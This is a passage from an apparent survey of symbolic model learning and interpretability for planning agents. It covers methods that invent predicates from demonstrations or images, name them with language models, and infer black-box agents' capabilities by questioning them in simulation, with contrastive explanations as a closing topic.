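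The pictures help with only some of the reading tasks. A person can use them to tell what the board will look like after each step of a given plan, but not why an action was unavailable or what it would do on another board. Each picture also shows the state that the planner predicts, so if a learned effect is wrong, the decoder may draw a plausible board that the real move would not produce.

### Relations learned from robot demonstrations

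Spatial relations between the objects a robot handles can be drawn even if they have no names. *From Reals to Logic and Back* (Shah, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses this in LAMP, a system that learns predicates and actions together. Its input is recordings of where the robot and each object were at each moment, along with each object's type, such as plank or gripper. The recordings don't mark where one action ends and the next begins.

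LAMP looks for relative positions that take up little space but occur in many successful demonstrations. A gripper can be almost anywhere relative to a plank, but to pick the plank up it has to pass through one of the few positions from which it can grasp it. LAMP scores a region, roughly, by dividing the fraction of successful demonstrations that pass through it by its volume. If the grasping positions make up 1 per cent of the space around the plank and 90 per cent of the successful demonstrations pass through them, their score is 0.9/0.01 = 90. A region that fills half the space and appears in every successful demonstration scores only 1/0.5 = 2.

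Each region that scores above a threshold becomes a predicate whose name consists of two object types and a number. For example, `gripper_plank_1` is true when the gripper is in region 1 relative to the plank, and `gripper_plank_0` is true when it is in none of the learned regions. Other predicates record whether a region still has enough free space for another object. LAMP then rewrites every demonstration as a sequence of symbolic states and groups the transitions in which the same predicates change. Each group becomes an action. Its effects are those changes, and its preconditions are the facts that were true before every transition in the group, minus some that appear incidental.

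The predicates and actions that LAMP invents work well for planning. In a domain about building with wooden planks, it invented 24 predicates and 12 actions from 50 demonstrations. About half of the demonstrations were random and did not reach the goal, and none had more than two planks. The learned model still solved every test, with up to 24 planks and plans of 50 actions on average. Shah and colleagues also compared LAMP with a planner that used abstractions written by an expert. Both solved every test in the plank domain and in a café domain. In a packing domain, LAMP solved 90 per cent of the tests and the planner with the expert's abstractions solved 95 per cent.

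Shah and colleagues examined the symbols by hand to judge how close they came to human intuition. LAMP also uses the regions to generate target positions for the robot, so the researchers could sample positions from each region and draw them as red dots around the object. They recognised relations such as a robot being near a table, a gripper being in position to grasp, and one plank lying parallel to another. They interpreted one action, `a9`, which takes two planks and a gripper, as placing one plank parallel to another that is already in place.

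Their reading is sensible, but the printed schema differs from it in small ways. They gloss `plank_plank_0` as "not parallel", but it is defined to mean that none of the learned relations holds between the planks, which also rules out one lying on top of the other. They gloss a free-space predicate as "no plank is parallel to this one", but any other object in that space would also make it false. With only planks on the table, this difference hardly matters. The effects of `a9` also leave the gripper's relation to the plank unchanged, so the robot is still holding the plank afterwards. Someone who knows the action only as "place parallel" would probably assume that the robot had let go.

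A reader may also have to interpret the symbols more than once. If planning fails on a new problem, LAMP adds the predicates that seem to be missing and works out all the actions again. After this update, `a9` may name a different action from the one the reader interpreted earlier.

### Predicates that begin as words

*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of interpreting numbered symbols by starting with words. Its method, pix2pred, has four steps. It receives a few demonstrations, each a series of images with the names of the objects and of the skills that a person performed between the images, such as `Pick` or `Cook`.

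1. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, lists facts that might matter, such as `cooked(patty1)`, with synonyms and antonyms. The program replaces the objects with variables to get candidate predicates, usually more than 100.
2. The same model judges whether each candidate is true, false or unknown in each image. The program counts "unknown" as false.
3. In simulated domains, a separate generator adds tests on numerical features, such as an object's height.
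4. A search repeatedly adds the candidate that most improves a planning score on the demonstrations, and stops when the gain becomes too small. Along the way the program learns action schemas over the chosen predicates.

The last step was essential. With all the candidates in the vocabulary, the method solved nothing. When the vision-language model chose the predicates itself, it included redundant ones, such as `Raw` alongside `Cooked`, and the learned schemas generalised poorly.

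Athalye and colleagues used GPT-4o in simulation and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a four-legged Spot robot with an arm. After six demonstrations of cleaning a table, the method produced a correct plan in all 15 tests with new objects, rooms or goals. After ten demonstrations with a juicing machine, it did so in 10 of 15. A vision-language model that planned directly from the images, with the demonstrations in its prompt, produced correct plans in 11 of the table-cleaning tests and 5 of the juicing tests.

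Names such as `cooked0(patty)` and `chopped0(lettuce)` are about as readable as a learned symbol can be. But the search selects predicates for how well they support planning, so it can choose a numerical test that works as well as a named predicate. This happened in a simulated kitchen where the robot has to turn on a burner and push a kettle onto it. The only predicate the method learned there is true when a surface's height coordinate is above 1.59. Turning the knob makes the predicate true, and the schema for boiling the kettle requires it. Taken literally, the model implies that turning the knob lifts the burner. In practice the test marks the burner as ready, which is all the planner needs, but a reader could discover that only from the two schemas that use it.

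Three versions of a simulated burger kitchen show how much luck is involved. In each, the robot can pick something up only if its hand is empty, and each time the method found a different symbol for this:

- `empty_hands0(robot)` in one version;
- a test that the gripper's `fingers` value is at most 0.5 in another;
- `clear5(robot)` in the third.

In all three, picking up an object deletes the fact and putting it down restores it, so the planner uses them in the same way. The last is the easiest to misread because the same schema also contains `Clear(robot)`, a predicate the researchers supplied, which means that nothing is on top of the robot.

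Familiar names can also appear in schemas that no person would write. In the juicing domain, the robot may put a container under the waste valve only if `IsPlastic0(container)` is true. Presumably the container was plastic in every demonstration of that step, so the learning procedure had no example to rule the condition out. A reader will easily understand the condition and wrongly conclude that the juicer needs a plastic waste container. In a coffee-making domain, pouring a cup makes `JugFilled0(jug)` false, which sounds as if the jug is now empty, but another schema lets the robot fill a second cup from the same jug. Perhaps the vision-language model applied "filled" only to a full jug, but a reader can't tell from the name alone.

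### Names attached to trained classifiers

In pix2pred, a predicate's name is part of its grounding function. To check whether a patty is cooked, the program puts the words `cooked(patty1)` in a prompt with the camera images and uses the model's answer as the truth value. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes UniPred, a system that separates the name from the grounding function. A language model proposes a predicate and predicts which actions make it true or false. A small neural network then learns from the demonstrations when the predicate is true, without labelled examples.

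UniPred trains each classifier on the effects the language model predicts instead of on labels. Suppose a robot picks up a toy, puts it back and picks it up again, and the language model proposes a predicate that picking changes from false to true and placing changes from true to false. The classifier can fit this by returning false, true, false and true for the four states. Now suppose the language model proposes instead that placing leaves the predicate unchanged. The predicate must then be true after the first pick and stay true when the robot puts the toy down, but it must also be false just before the second pick. No classifier can satisfy this, so the training error stays high. UniPred reports the error to the language model, which revises its proposal. A search like the one in pix2pred then selects the predicates that help with planning.

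UniPred also builds compound conditions from its basic predicates. For example, the robot can wipe a table only when no toys are on it. Removing a toy clears the table only if it was the last one, so "the table is clear" is not a consistent effect of any action. UniPred therefore learns a predicate for a single toy and a table and computes the compound condition from it. Wang and colleagues print the result as `∀?toy.¬P_toy_table_0(?toy, ?table)`. Its structure closely matches "no toy is on the table", but the reader has to guess that `P_toy_table_0` means "on".

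With GPT-4o as the language model, UniPred solved between 81.6 and 100 per cent of the test tasks in five simulated domains. The range was 78.4 to 100 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 75.6 to 100 per cent with Qwen-Plus. IVNTR, an earlier method that trains similar classifiers without a language model, did about as well in the three domains where Wang and colleagues report results for it, but took three to four times as long to learn. In a block-stacking domain, a PDDL model that the language model wrote without UniPred's training loop solved 63.6 per cent of the test tasks, against 81.6 per cent for UniPred. Wang and colleagues note that such models usually had valid syntax but often lacked important preconditions or effects.

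Wang and colleagues' most useful experiment for the question of readability compares their method with pix2pred on photographs of real, cluttered tables. Without prompts written for the domain, pix2pred failed to propose key predicates such as `HandEmpty`. They then gave it a correct set of predicates, so that GPT-4o only had to judge the images.

| Version | Table cleaning, test tasks solved | Retrieving objects from clutter, test tasks solved |
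|---|---|---|
| pix2pred with correct predicates | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| The same, with some correct truth values supplied | 73.3% | 87.3% |
| UniPred | 92.0% | 98.0% |

The names are identical in the first two rows, so all of the improvement comes from judging more accurately when they apply. The researchers supplied the values for whether the robot was near the box. GPT-4o still made errors, such as confusing a target inside the box with one that the box was only blocking.

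A model that rarely misjudges a single fact can still often get the whole state wrong. If a state contains 40 facts and the model judges each correctly 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole state right with probability 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45. A person who checked a few facts at random would probably find them all correct.

This comparison is less favorable to pix2pred than the original study was. Athalye and colleagues gave their robot `HandEmpty` and `Holding` from the start because its cameras could not see its hand, and they used a different vision-language model on different scenes. But they found the same weakness. They examined the failures by hand and traced all the real-robot failures, and most of the simulated ones, to the vision-language model misjudging a predicate during a test. In the juicing domain, the model could not tell whether a cup was under a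 particular valve, even when they shifted the predicate's name between `UnderWasteValve`, `ReadyToReceiveWaste` and `WithinWasteRegion`. They solved the problem by marking and labelling the two areas on the table.

### Naming predicates afterwards

If a method leaves its predicates unnamed, a language model could name them afterwards. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tried this on logic programs, which are sets of rules for deriving new facts from given ones. Systems that learn such rules often invent a helper predicate with a name like `inv1`. For example, a helper that is true of mothers and fathers shortens the definition of "grandparent", and a person would call that helper `parent`.

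Gentili and colleagues mostly took rules whose predicates had known names, hid some of the names, and asked seven language models to restore them. Each model suggested three names per predicate and selected one. Four models then scored the names, giving 1 point for a correct and precise name, 0.5 for one that was correct but too general, and 0 for a wrong one. Fourteen people later scored most of the same names. The main tests, in January and February 2025, used GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Command R+ and three small open models.

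The larger models did well on familiar material. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Command R+ named all five hidden family relations, and Gemini missed one. On 16 predicates from arithmetic, GPT-4o and o3-mini got nearly all right and Gemini made two mistakes. Of the small models, Falcon3 got 12 right, Llama 3.2 got 9, and FalconMamba only repeated the rules. When the researchers asked for one name at a time and filled in the earlier ones, FalconMamba rose to 11, but Falcon3 fell to 10 and Llama to 8.

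The mistakes show how a plausible name can mislead. For a predicate that means "is a divisor of", most models suggested a version of "is divisible by", which reverses the relation. The model judges preferred the wrong name, but the human judges picked the right one. In a rule that computes the least common multiple of two numbers, the hidden helpers were multiplication and division. The model judges preferred `findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate` and `computeLcmFromGcd`, which describe where the helpers appear in the rule instead of what they compute. For one family relation, however, eight of the fourteen human judges gave full or partial credit to the incorrect name `ancestor`.

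Specialised material was much harder. Gentili and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o3-mini on rules about the structure of chemical compounds, with 24 names hidden. They could not tell whether the models' suggestions were meaningful and called the attempt unsuccessful, though they note that hiding nearly every name made this test unusually severe. They also tried one rule set that a learning program had produced, about which places can be reached by road. Its helper predicate covers both two-way and one-way roads. In summer 2025, GPT-5 suggested `direct_connection` and two other models suggested `is_connected`. The researchers accept these names as plausible, but neither shows that the connection may run in only one direction.

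### When the name and the grounding disagree

Renaming works on logic programs because the rules define the helper completely. Anyone who doubts the name `parent` can check it against the two rules about mothers and fathers. In a planner that works from images, the schemas show only how a predicate is used, and the grounding function determines when it is true. A language model that read the schemas for the kitchen might call the height test `burner_on`. The name would fit both schemas, but a reader would expect the predicate to depend on heat or the position of the knob, when it depends on a height coordinate. Occhipinti, Bonet and Geffner's `armempty` has the same problem, although people chose the name. The predicate tests whether every key lies in some cell.

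The methods differ in what ties a name to its grounding and in how far anyone has tested the tie.

| Method | Where the name comes from | What decides whether the predicate is true | Evidence that the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latplan | There is none | The encoder network | Does not apply |
| LAMP | Researchers interpret a numbered region | Relative position of two objects | Researchers looked at sampled positions |
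| pix2pred | A vision-language model proposes it | The same model's answer about the images | Researchers traced failures by hand; Wang and colleagues replaced some answers with correct ones |
| UniPred | A language model proposes it with its effects | A classifier trained on those effects | Error on held-out transitions |
| Renaming | A language model reads the rules | The rules | Models and people scored the names |

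Wang and colleagues' substitution experiment comes closest to measuring the agreement. It shows that wrong truth values made planning succeed less often, but it does not give the proportion of images in which `Near(robot, box)` matched a person's judgement. UniPred's own test checks whether a predicate changes when the proposed effects require it to. Suppose the camera loses sight of a toy whenever the gripper closes around it. "The robot is holding the toy" and "the toy is out of view" then change at the same moments, and a classifier for either would pass. If the classifier had learned the second, the name `Holding` would still fit every demonstration, but it would be wrong once somebody put a box in front of the toy.

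In pix2pred, a predicate's truth value can still fail to match its name, although the link seems closer because the model answers a question that contains the name. Along with the image it must judge, the model receives the previous image, its earlier answers and the name of the skill that has just run. The prompt asks it to describe the changes it expects before it describes what it sees. Athalye and colleagues found that this made the labels much more accurate. However, their demonstrations contain only successful actions, so the expected changes are nearly always correct during training. After a failed grasp, the same prompt might lead the model to report that the robot is holding the object. The procedure also counts "unknown" as false. In a sample response from the burger kitchen, the model answers "unknown" for both `available(robot)` and `busy(robot)`, so the symbolic state describes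 a robot that is neither available nor busy.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show people a set of images, ask in which of them a predicate is true, and compare the answers with those of the grounding function. They would have to report errors separately for images where the predicate is true and where it is false. If the robot is holding something in only 5 per cent of the images, a function that always returns false matches people's answers 95 per cent of the time. The images should also include situations that the demonstrations lacked, because in those situations `Holding` can be true when "out of view" is false, or the reverse.

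The real-robot experiments used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the newest model in the renaming study was GPT-5, released in August 2025. Current vision-language models may well make fewer mistakes about cups and valves. But better vision would not remove a precondition like `IsPlastic0`, since the containers may really have been plastic. The robot would have to try a glass container to learn that the material doesn't matter.

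## Recovering an agent's abilities by questioning it

Researchers at Arizona State University have developed several methods that automate trials like the one with the glass container. Their programs choose the situations in which to run an agent, then infer the preconditions and effects of its actions from the outcomes. People supply the predicates and their grounding functions in advance, so nobody has to guess afterwards what a symbol such as `z36` means. The remaining question is whether the description is true of the agent.

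### Questions that separate two models

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) treats the agent as a black box that accepts instructions. Its agent interrogation algorithm needs the user's predicates, the names of the agent's actions and a simulator. The agent itself need not contain any predicates. A question consists of a starting state and a short list of actions. The agent tries to carry out the actions in the simulator, and the answer is the number of steps it completed and the state in which it stopped.

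The algorithm has to fill in the action schemas. Each pair of a predicate and an action has two slots, one in the precondition and one in the effect, with three options each. The action may require a fact to be true, require it to be false or not depend on it, and it may make the fact true, make it false or leave it unchanged. Five predicates and three actions give 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 slots, and so 3³⁰ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁴ candidate models. Verma and colleagues leave out redundant combinations, such as an action that requires a fact and then makes it true. That reduces the options for each pair from nine to seven, which still leaves 7¹⁵, or almost 5 × 10¹², models.

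There are too many models to test one at a time, so the algorithm works through the slots instead. For example, to find out whether the corridor robot's `open-door` depends on the light, the program starts the robot at the door with the key in its gripper and the light on. The door opens, which rules out "the light must be off" and with it a third of all the candidates, about 7 × 10¹³. The program then repeats the test with the light off. The door opens again, which rules out "the light must be on" and leaves only "the light does not matter". Each slot starts with three options and ends with one, so settling it takes at most two eliminations, and settling thirty slots takes at most 60.

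Failures are harder to interpret than successes. If the robot cannot open the door without the key, the reason may be the missing key or some other precondition that the algorithm has not yet determined. The algorithm therefore discards a candidate only when the agent completes every step of the question. After a failure, it searches its recorded states for one in which the action works, then changes facts one at a time to find out which matter.

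An ordinary planner constructs the questions. Suppose two candidate models differ only in whether `open-door` makes `locked(door)` false. The program gives the planner two copies of every fact, one for each candidate. The planner's goal is to reach a situation where the copies differ or where only one candidate allows the next action. If the key is on the floor, the planner might return "pick up the key, go to the door, open it". After the third step, the door is still locked in one copy and unlocked in the other. Verma and colleagues prove that the planning problem has a solution exactly when some question distinguishes the two candidates. In their tests, no question needed more than three steps.

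They tested the algorithm on ten agents that ran standard planning models hidden from the program, and on two agents that reported states as images. For the image-based agents, they wrote a classifier for each predicate. The table gives some of the results, with the slots counted as above. These counts are upper limits, because a predicate fits an action only if the action has suitable parameters.

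| Domain | Predicates | Actions | Slots, at most | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |
| Sokoban, from images | 35 | 3 | 210 | 201 |
| Doors, from images | 10 | 2 | 40 | 252 |

Most agents needed fewer questions than there were slots, partly because the program reuses stored answers. Doors was the exception, needing 252 questions for at most 40 slots. The count may be high because the limit of two per slot applies to eliminations, and a question that the agent cannot complete eliminates nothing.

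Verma and colleagues also ran FAMA, which learns action schemas from recordings it does not choose. FAMA sometimes got close to the right model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as it received more recordings. The researchers attribute this to recordings that do not cover everything an action can do, which lead FAMA to add spurious conditions much like `IsPlastic0`.

The interrogation algorithm is guaranteed to finish and to return only models that make the same predictions as the agent's own, provided the user's predicates can express the agent's model in simple schemas. These schemas join preconditions with "and" and give each action one definite effect. If the only available predicate is `near(door)`, the corridor robot's "open door" skill doesn't meet this condition, and the same question can get two different answers. Errors in the simulator also cause errors in the description.

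### From keystrokes to capabilities

A person with an accurate model of an agent's basic actions may still not know what the agent can do. In a small video game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, a character called Link must defeat a monster called Ganon, pick up a key and leave through a door. The agent's actions are keystrokes, and E either picks up the key or defeats Ganon, depending on what Link is facing. A perfect schema for E would not show whether a particular agent ever reaches Ganon, because that depends on the planner or policy that chooses the keystrokes.

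In their later work on capability discovery, Verma and colleagues instead describe what the agent achieves with its keystrokes. Their program first gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a state to reach, and records every state the agent passes through. It then translates the recordings into the user's vocabulary, which for this game includes `at`, `clear`, `alive`, `next_to` and `has_key`. None of these predicates represents which way Link is facing, so when Link turns around, the symbolic state stays the same. The program drops these repeated states and treats each remaining change as a candidate capability.

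Suppose Link is in cell 6 and Ganon is next to him in cell 5. Link turns, which changes nothing in the translation, and the agent presses E. Four facts then change at once: Ganon is no longer alive, no longer in cell 5 and no longer next to Link, and cell 5 is clear. The program replaces Link, Ganon and the two cells with variables, and merges this candidate with any others that have the same form. In PDDL-like notation, the finished description is roughly:

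```
(:capability c4
  :parameters   (?player ?cell1 ?monster ?cell2)
  :precondition (and (at ?player ?cell1) (at ?monster ?cell2)
                     (alive ?monster) (next_to ?monster))
  :effect       (and (clear ?cell2) (not (alive ?monster))
                     (not (at ?monster ?cell2))
                     (not (next_to ?monster))))
```

The program labels this capability `c4`, and "defeat Ganon" is a person's summary of it. Unlike Latplan's `a1`, `c4` is described in words that the user supplied, so the user can check the summary against its conditions and effects.

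Recordings alone do not complete such a description. If a capability also switches on a light, for example, recordings don't show that effect when the light was already on. The program therefore uses the interrogation algorithm to fill in the remaining slots. Because the agent has no command for `c4`, the program works out the symbolic states that a sequence of capabilities should pass through, finds a detailed game state for each, and tells the agent to travel from one to the next.

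To find out how `alive` enters the precondition of `c4`, for instance, the program takes a state in which Ganon stands next to Link and an otherwise identical state in which Ganon is gone. The agent gets from the first to the second using whatever keystrokes its planner or policy selects. It could not do this if `c4` required Ganon to be dead, so the program discards that option. To distinguish "must be alive" from "does not matter", the program would need a state in which a dead Ganon is still next to Link. The game may have no such state, in which case the two descriptions are equivalent in every situation that can occur.

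### What the guarantees require

Verma and colleagues prove that the finished description accounts for every recorded change, and that adding another condition or effect would contradict the behaviour of some agent that fits the same recordings. They also prove that every capability in the description is realizable. If random recordings keep arriving and each capability has some chance of appearing in them, the probability of finding all the capabilities approaches 1, but the theorem gives no bound on how many recordings are needed.

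These results hold for an agent that does not change, in a world where the same action in the same state always has the same result and the program has access to the whole state. The vocabulary must also be expressive enough to describe the agent's capabilities with a deterministic model.

The proofs also assume local connectivity, which means that when several detailed states share a symbolic description, the agent's primitive actions can take it from any of them to any other. Link's direction satisfies this assumption because Link can always turn around. The corridor robot satisfies it if it can roll back and forth among the cells that count as near the door, but not if a step in the floor stops it from moving from cell 5 to cell 6. In that case, a program that had seen the robot open the door from cell 6 might wrongly conclude that the robot can open it whenever it is near the door.

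Both local connectivity and realizability, as Verma and colleagues define them, concern what *some* sequence of primitive actions could achieve. An agent that searches exhaustively will find that sequence, but a fixed policy may never choose it. Suppose the policy sends the robot to its charger whenever it is in cell 5. The robot is still physically able to move to cell 6 and open the door, so "it can open the door from cell 5" satisfies the definition, but it would mislead a person who expected the robot to do so.

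The computational tests used four grid games: the Zelda game, one about cooking tuna pasta from ingredients that may be locked away, one about pushing blocks into holes to reach a piece of cheese, and one about assembling a snowman in the right order. Some agents used A*, a standard search algorithm, and others followed a policy. For both types, the number of questions rose with the size of the grid in all four games. The policy agents needed more questions in almost every case, because many of the requested journeys did not match what their policies would do. However, the policy agents answered each question faster because they did not have to search.

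The policy agents were hand-coded, although the method allows for trained ones. The tests therefore show that the program can describe an agent without looking inside it, but not how well it would describe a neural network that behaves inconsistently. Verma and colleagues also tested the Zelda descriptions on people, but that test did not measure whether the descriptions were correct.

### Agents that change after the first assessment

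A description of an agent's abilities becomes outdated when a sensor fails or someone updates the software. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, give the example of a rover that could collect rock samples with a half-full battery but needs a full one after an update. Mission planners who still rely on the old description will send it to places where it can't collect samples.

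The program DAAISy takes the old model and a few recordings of the agent's current behaviour. It uses the recordings to mark the slots that may be out of date, then questions the agent only about those. New abilities are fairly easy to notice. For example, if the old schema for `open-door` requires the light to be on and a recording shows the robot opening the door in the dark, that condition must no longer apply.

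Lost abilities are harder to notice, because a recording of successful actions shows only what the agent can do. Nayyar and colleagues address this by having the agent plan optimally, so that it always takes a shortest route. A detour would not otherwise be evidence of a lost ability. Suppose a new arm has made a robot too wide for a narrow passage. In a recording, it takes six steps to reach a room that would take two under the old model. The program compares the two routes from the start and marks the first action where they differ, here "enter the passage", for questioning.

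Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy on six standard planning domains, with one recording of ten actions for each. When half the slots had changed, it needed an average of 6.5 questions in Gripper and 61 in Rovers, while the full interrogation algorithm needed 15 and 316 to reach the same accuracy. But full interrogation eventually gets every slot right. DAAISy may not, because it never asks about changes that its recording did not reveal. When every slot had changed, its accuracy was at least 50 per cent in all six domains, but 50 per cent is too low for anyone to rely on the description. The researchers also altered slots at random, whereas a real software update might change several related actions together. These tests do not show whether that would make the changes easier or harder to find.

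### Actions with uncertain outcomes

Real robots sometimes drop things, so a schema that gives an action only one possible effect is often false. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) allows a capability to have several possible outcomes. In its example, a café robot trying to pick up an item succeeds with probability 0.7, loses its charge with probability 0.2 and otherwise changes nothing.

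If an agent's first action fails, the second may not make sense, so a fixed list of actions is a poor question to ask it. The program QACE instead gives the agent a small policy, such as "if your arm is empty and there is an item on the table, pick it up; if you are holding an item, take it to the dishwasher". The agent carries out each policy several times (five in the experiments). QACE first works out which preconditions and outcomes are possible, then estimates the probability of each outcome from how often it occurred.

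If the vocabulary can express the agent's true model, the list of preconditions and possible outcomes is correct. The probabilities converge to the true ones as repetitions increase, provided that each capability has some state from which all its outcomes look different. For example, if pressing a switch sometimes turns on the light and sometimes does nothing, someone who tries it only when the light is already on will never learn how often it works, because both outcomes look the same.

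Verma and colleagues had QACE learn a model of each agent from one small problem, with no more than seven objects, and then tested the models on larger problems. They compared QACE with GLIB, a method that explores by setting itself goals, on four simulated agents. QACE needed at most 4 per cent of the samples that the better-performing version of GLIB used before it stopped improving. GLIB was slightly faster in only one case, a warehouse robot with two capabilities. QACE also learned an accurate model of the café robot, whose software was not compatible with GLIB. However, QACE must be given the names of an agent's capabilities in advance, so it cannot discover unlisted ones.

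### Agents built on language models

*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) presents PCML, a program that both discovers a trained agent's capabilities and models their uncertain outcomes. PCML identifies each capability by an intent, a condition to bring about, such as "the door is open". It collects possible intents from the changes it observes, then gives them to the agent as instructions and records what happens, including side effects. For each intent, it groups the states from which it has seen the same set of outcomes. Each group becomes a rule with a condition, which may contain "or", and a probability for each outcome.

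PCML keeps two models to find where its knowledge is incomplete. Suppose there are 64 symbolic states, and the agent has opened the door from all ten that the program has tried. The pessimistic model predicts success from those ten and makes no prediction about the rest. The optimistic model predicts success from all 64. The program then looks for a course of action likely to lead to a state where the models disagree. It does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which compares choices by simulating many possible continuations. PCML then runs the agent, updates both models and repeats the process until time runs out or new trials stop adding information.

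Once the two models agree, both are correct about what can happen, provided that the vocabulary can express the agent's behaviour and the program has observed every possible outcome in every state. The second condition is hard to confirm, because an outcome with a probability of 0.1 has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of not appearing in ten trials. The estimated probabilities become exact only as the number of trials approaches infinity.

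The learned models revealed some odd behaviour. In MiniGrid, a small grid world with locked doors and lava, an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini had to fetch a blue key from the south-west quarter. It succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts from the north-west, but failed when it started near the key. When told to go to the north-west, it got there only 10 per cent of the time, and picked up a key and opened a door that it did not need. A simulated robot arm controlled by Llama-3.1-8B put the green block on the yellow one in about 6 per cent of attempts, and in 40 per cent it picked up the whole tower. Someone who read "put green on yellow" in a list of the robot's skills would not have expected these results.

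To check the models, Bramblett and colleagues ran each agent for a thousand further episodes and compared the observed frequencies of outcomes with the predicted ones. In MiniGrid, the better of two versions of PCML had an average error about 60 per cent lower than that of a version that chose its trials at random. It did equally well in Overcooked, a kitchen game played by an agent trained with reinforcement learning. For the robot arm the reduction was only about 20 per cent, which they attribute to the arm's highly random behaviour. Both language models were small even for 2025, so these success rates are little guide to how current agents would perform. The method should still work on current agents, since it needs only a simulator, an agent that takes instructions and a grounding function for each predicate.

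PCML's descriptions can be much harder to read than `c4`. PCML returns the pessimistic model, in which a condition is a list of complete states joined by "or". Ten states over six facts make 60 entries to read, unless some of the states combine into a shorter condition. PCML stores these conditions as decision diagrams, a compact format designed for computation. A person can look up what the agent is likely to do from a particular state, but may struggle to say in a sentence when the agent can open the door.

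## Symbolic substitutes for trained policies

Most questions about an agent can be answered without a full account of its abilities. Someone watching a robot usually wants to know why it did not choose a particular alternative, and one missing fact may be enough to answer. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) construct such answers for agents whose internal representations people cannot read, such as neural networks or game simulators. They use the term "vocabulary mismatch" for the obstacle that the agent's calculations rely on different distinctions from those in the user's question. Like Kambhampati and colleagues, they think the system should do the translating, whatever representation it uses internally.

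### A question about Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari platform game Montezuma's Revenge, a character has to climb down to the lowest floor, jump over a skull and get to a key. Suppose the agent presents this plan and the user asks why the character doesn't simply walk left instead of jumping. Researchers call the user's alternative a foil. The program first runs the foil in the simulator. If the foil is as good as the plan, the agent can switch to it. If it fails at some step or works less well than the plan, the program looks for a reason in the user's vocabulary. Here the foil fails because the character walks into the skull and dies.

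Each concept in the vocabulary, such as `skull_on_left`, has a classifier that detects it in the game's memory. Sreedharan and colleagues chose ten concepts for each screen and added the negation of each. Exactly ten of these twenty are false in any state, so the search for the missing precondition starts with the ten that are false where the move failed. The program takes random walks from states along the plan and tries walking left in the states it reaches. Whenever the move works while a candidate is false, the program drops that candidate. For example, `on_rope` starts as a candidate because the character is not on a rope when it meets the skull, but the program drops it once the character walks left along an ordinary floor. `not_skull_on_left` remains, and the user learns that the move failed because this condition was false.

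The answer depends on what counts as failure. The researchers counted any move that killed the character or left it where it was as a failure, so "walking left requires that there is no skull on the left" is a rule for staying alive, even though the game allows the move. The answer also may not hold on another screen, because all the samples come from near the plan or the foil.

For a foil that works but costs too much, the program looks for facts that make its steps expensive. It defines the cost of an action a, given a set of concepts C, as a minimum:

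cost(C, a) = the lowest cost of a in any state where every concept in C is true.

The user can read this as "at least". In one example, the game has an extra attack move that costs at least 500 when the skull is on the left. The agent's whole plan costs 20, so this fact alone shows that the foil costs more. The search starts with one concept for each step of the foil and allows more only if the minimum costs don't add up to more than the plan's cost.

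### How much confidence an answer deserves

A concept that is nearly always true will survive the search whether or not it matters. Let p be the current probability that a concept is a precondition of the action, and q the share of all sampled states in which the concept is true. If the action works in a state where the concept is true, Bayes' rule changes p to

p / (p + q(1 − p)).

A real precondition must be true whenever the action works, while an irrelevant concept is true only with its usual frequency q, assuming it is equally common in states where the action works and elsewhere. Let p be the initial probability that a concept is a precondition. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, one success in which the concept is true raises that probability to 0.83, and three raise it to 0.99. With q = 0.9995, a hundred such successes raise it only to 0.51.

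The program has to account for the classifier's mistakes. Let t be the probability that the classifier reports the concept when it is true, and f the probability that it reports the concept when it is false. If the concept is a precondition and the action worked, the classifier reports it with probability t. If the concept is irrelevant, that probability is tq + f(1 − q). These two values replace 1 and q in the formula, so a single missing report no longer rules out a concept as a precondition.

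Take t = 0.98, f = 0.01 and q = 0.9. For an irrelevant concept, the probability of a missing report is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.117. If the action works and the classifier does not report the concept, the probability that it is a precondition falls from 0.5 to

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.117) ≈ 0.15.

It takes 17 successes in which the concept is reported to bring the probability back to 0.5. Three missing reports in a row would instead take it below 0.01, the level at which Sreedharan and colleagues drop a concept. They needed this correction because, although their classifiers for Montezuma's Revenge were 99.72 per cent accurate on average, some of the weaker ones still eliminated the true precondition in the simple search and left no candidates.

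The researchers tested seven questions, four about failed foils in Montezuma's Revenge and three about variants of Sokoban. In one variant, the player must turn on a switch before pushing a box. In the others, a push costs 10 instead of 1 if the switch is off or the player stands on a pink cell. The search found the expected reason every time. Its average confidence was above 0.99 for both cost questions, but only about 0.5 for the three foils on the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge and 0.86 for the fourth. The preconditions on the first screen were negations of uncommon facts, so they were true almost everywhere and each success added little evidence. The search chose the right answer because it had eliminated all the other candidates. A system that showed only explanations with a confidence above 0.9 would have withheld all four correct answers for Montezuma's Revenge.

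Graduate students who had played Sokoban named 25 concepts for the switch variants and 38 for the variant with pink cells, of which the researchers used 18 and 32 respectively. The researchers wrote scripts based on the students' descriptions to label training examples. The resulting classifiers were more than 99 per cent accurate, but that figure measures agreement with the scripts, not with the students.

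### When the user has no word for the reason

If every candidate drops out, the program reports that the vocabulary is incomplete. Sreedharan and colleagues then suggest expanding the vocabulary by having the user supply more concepts, which the program tests like the others.

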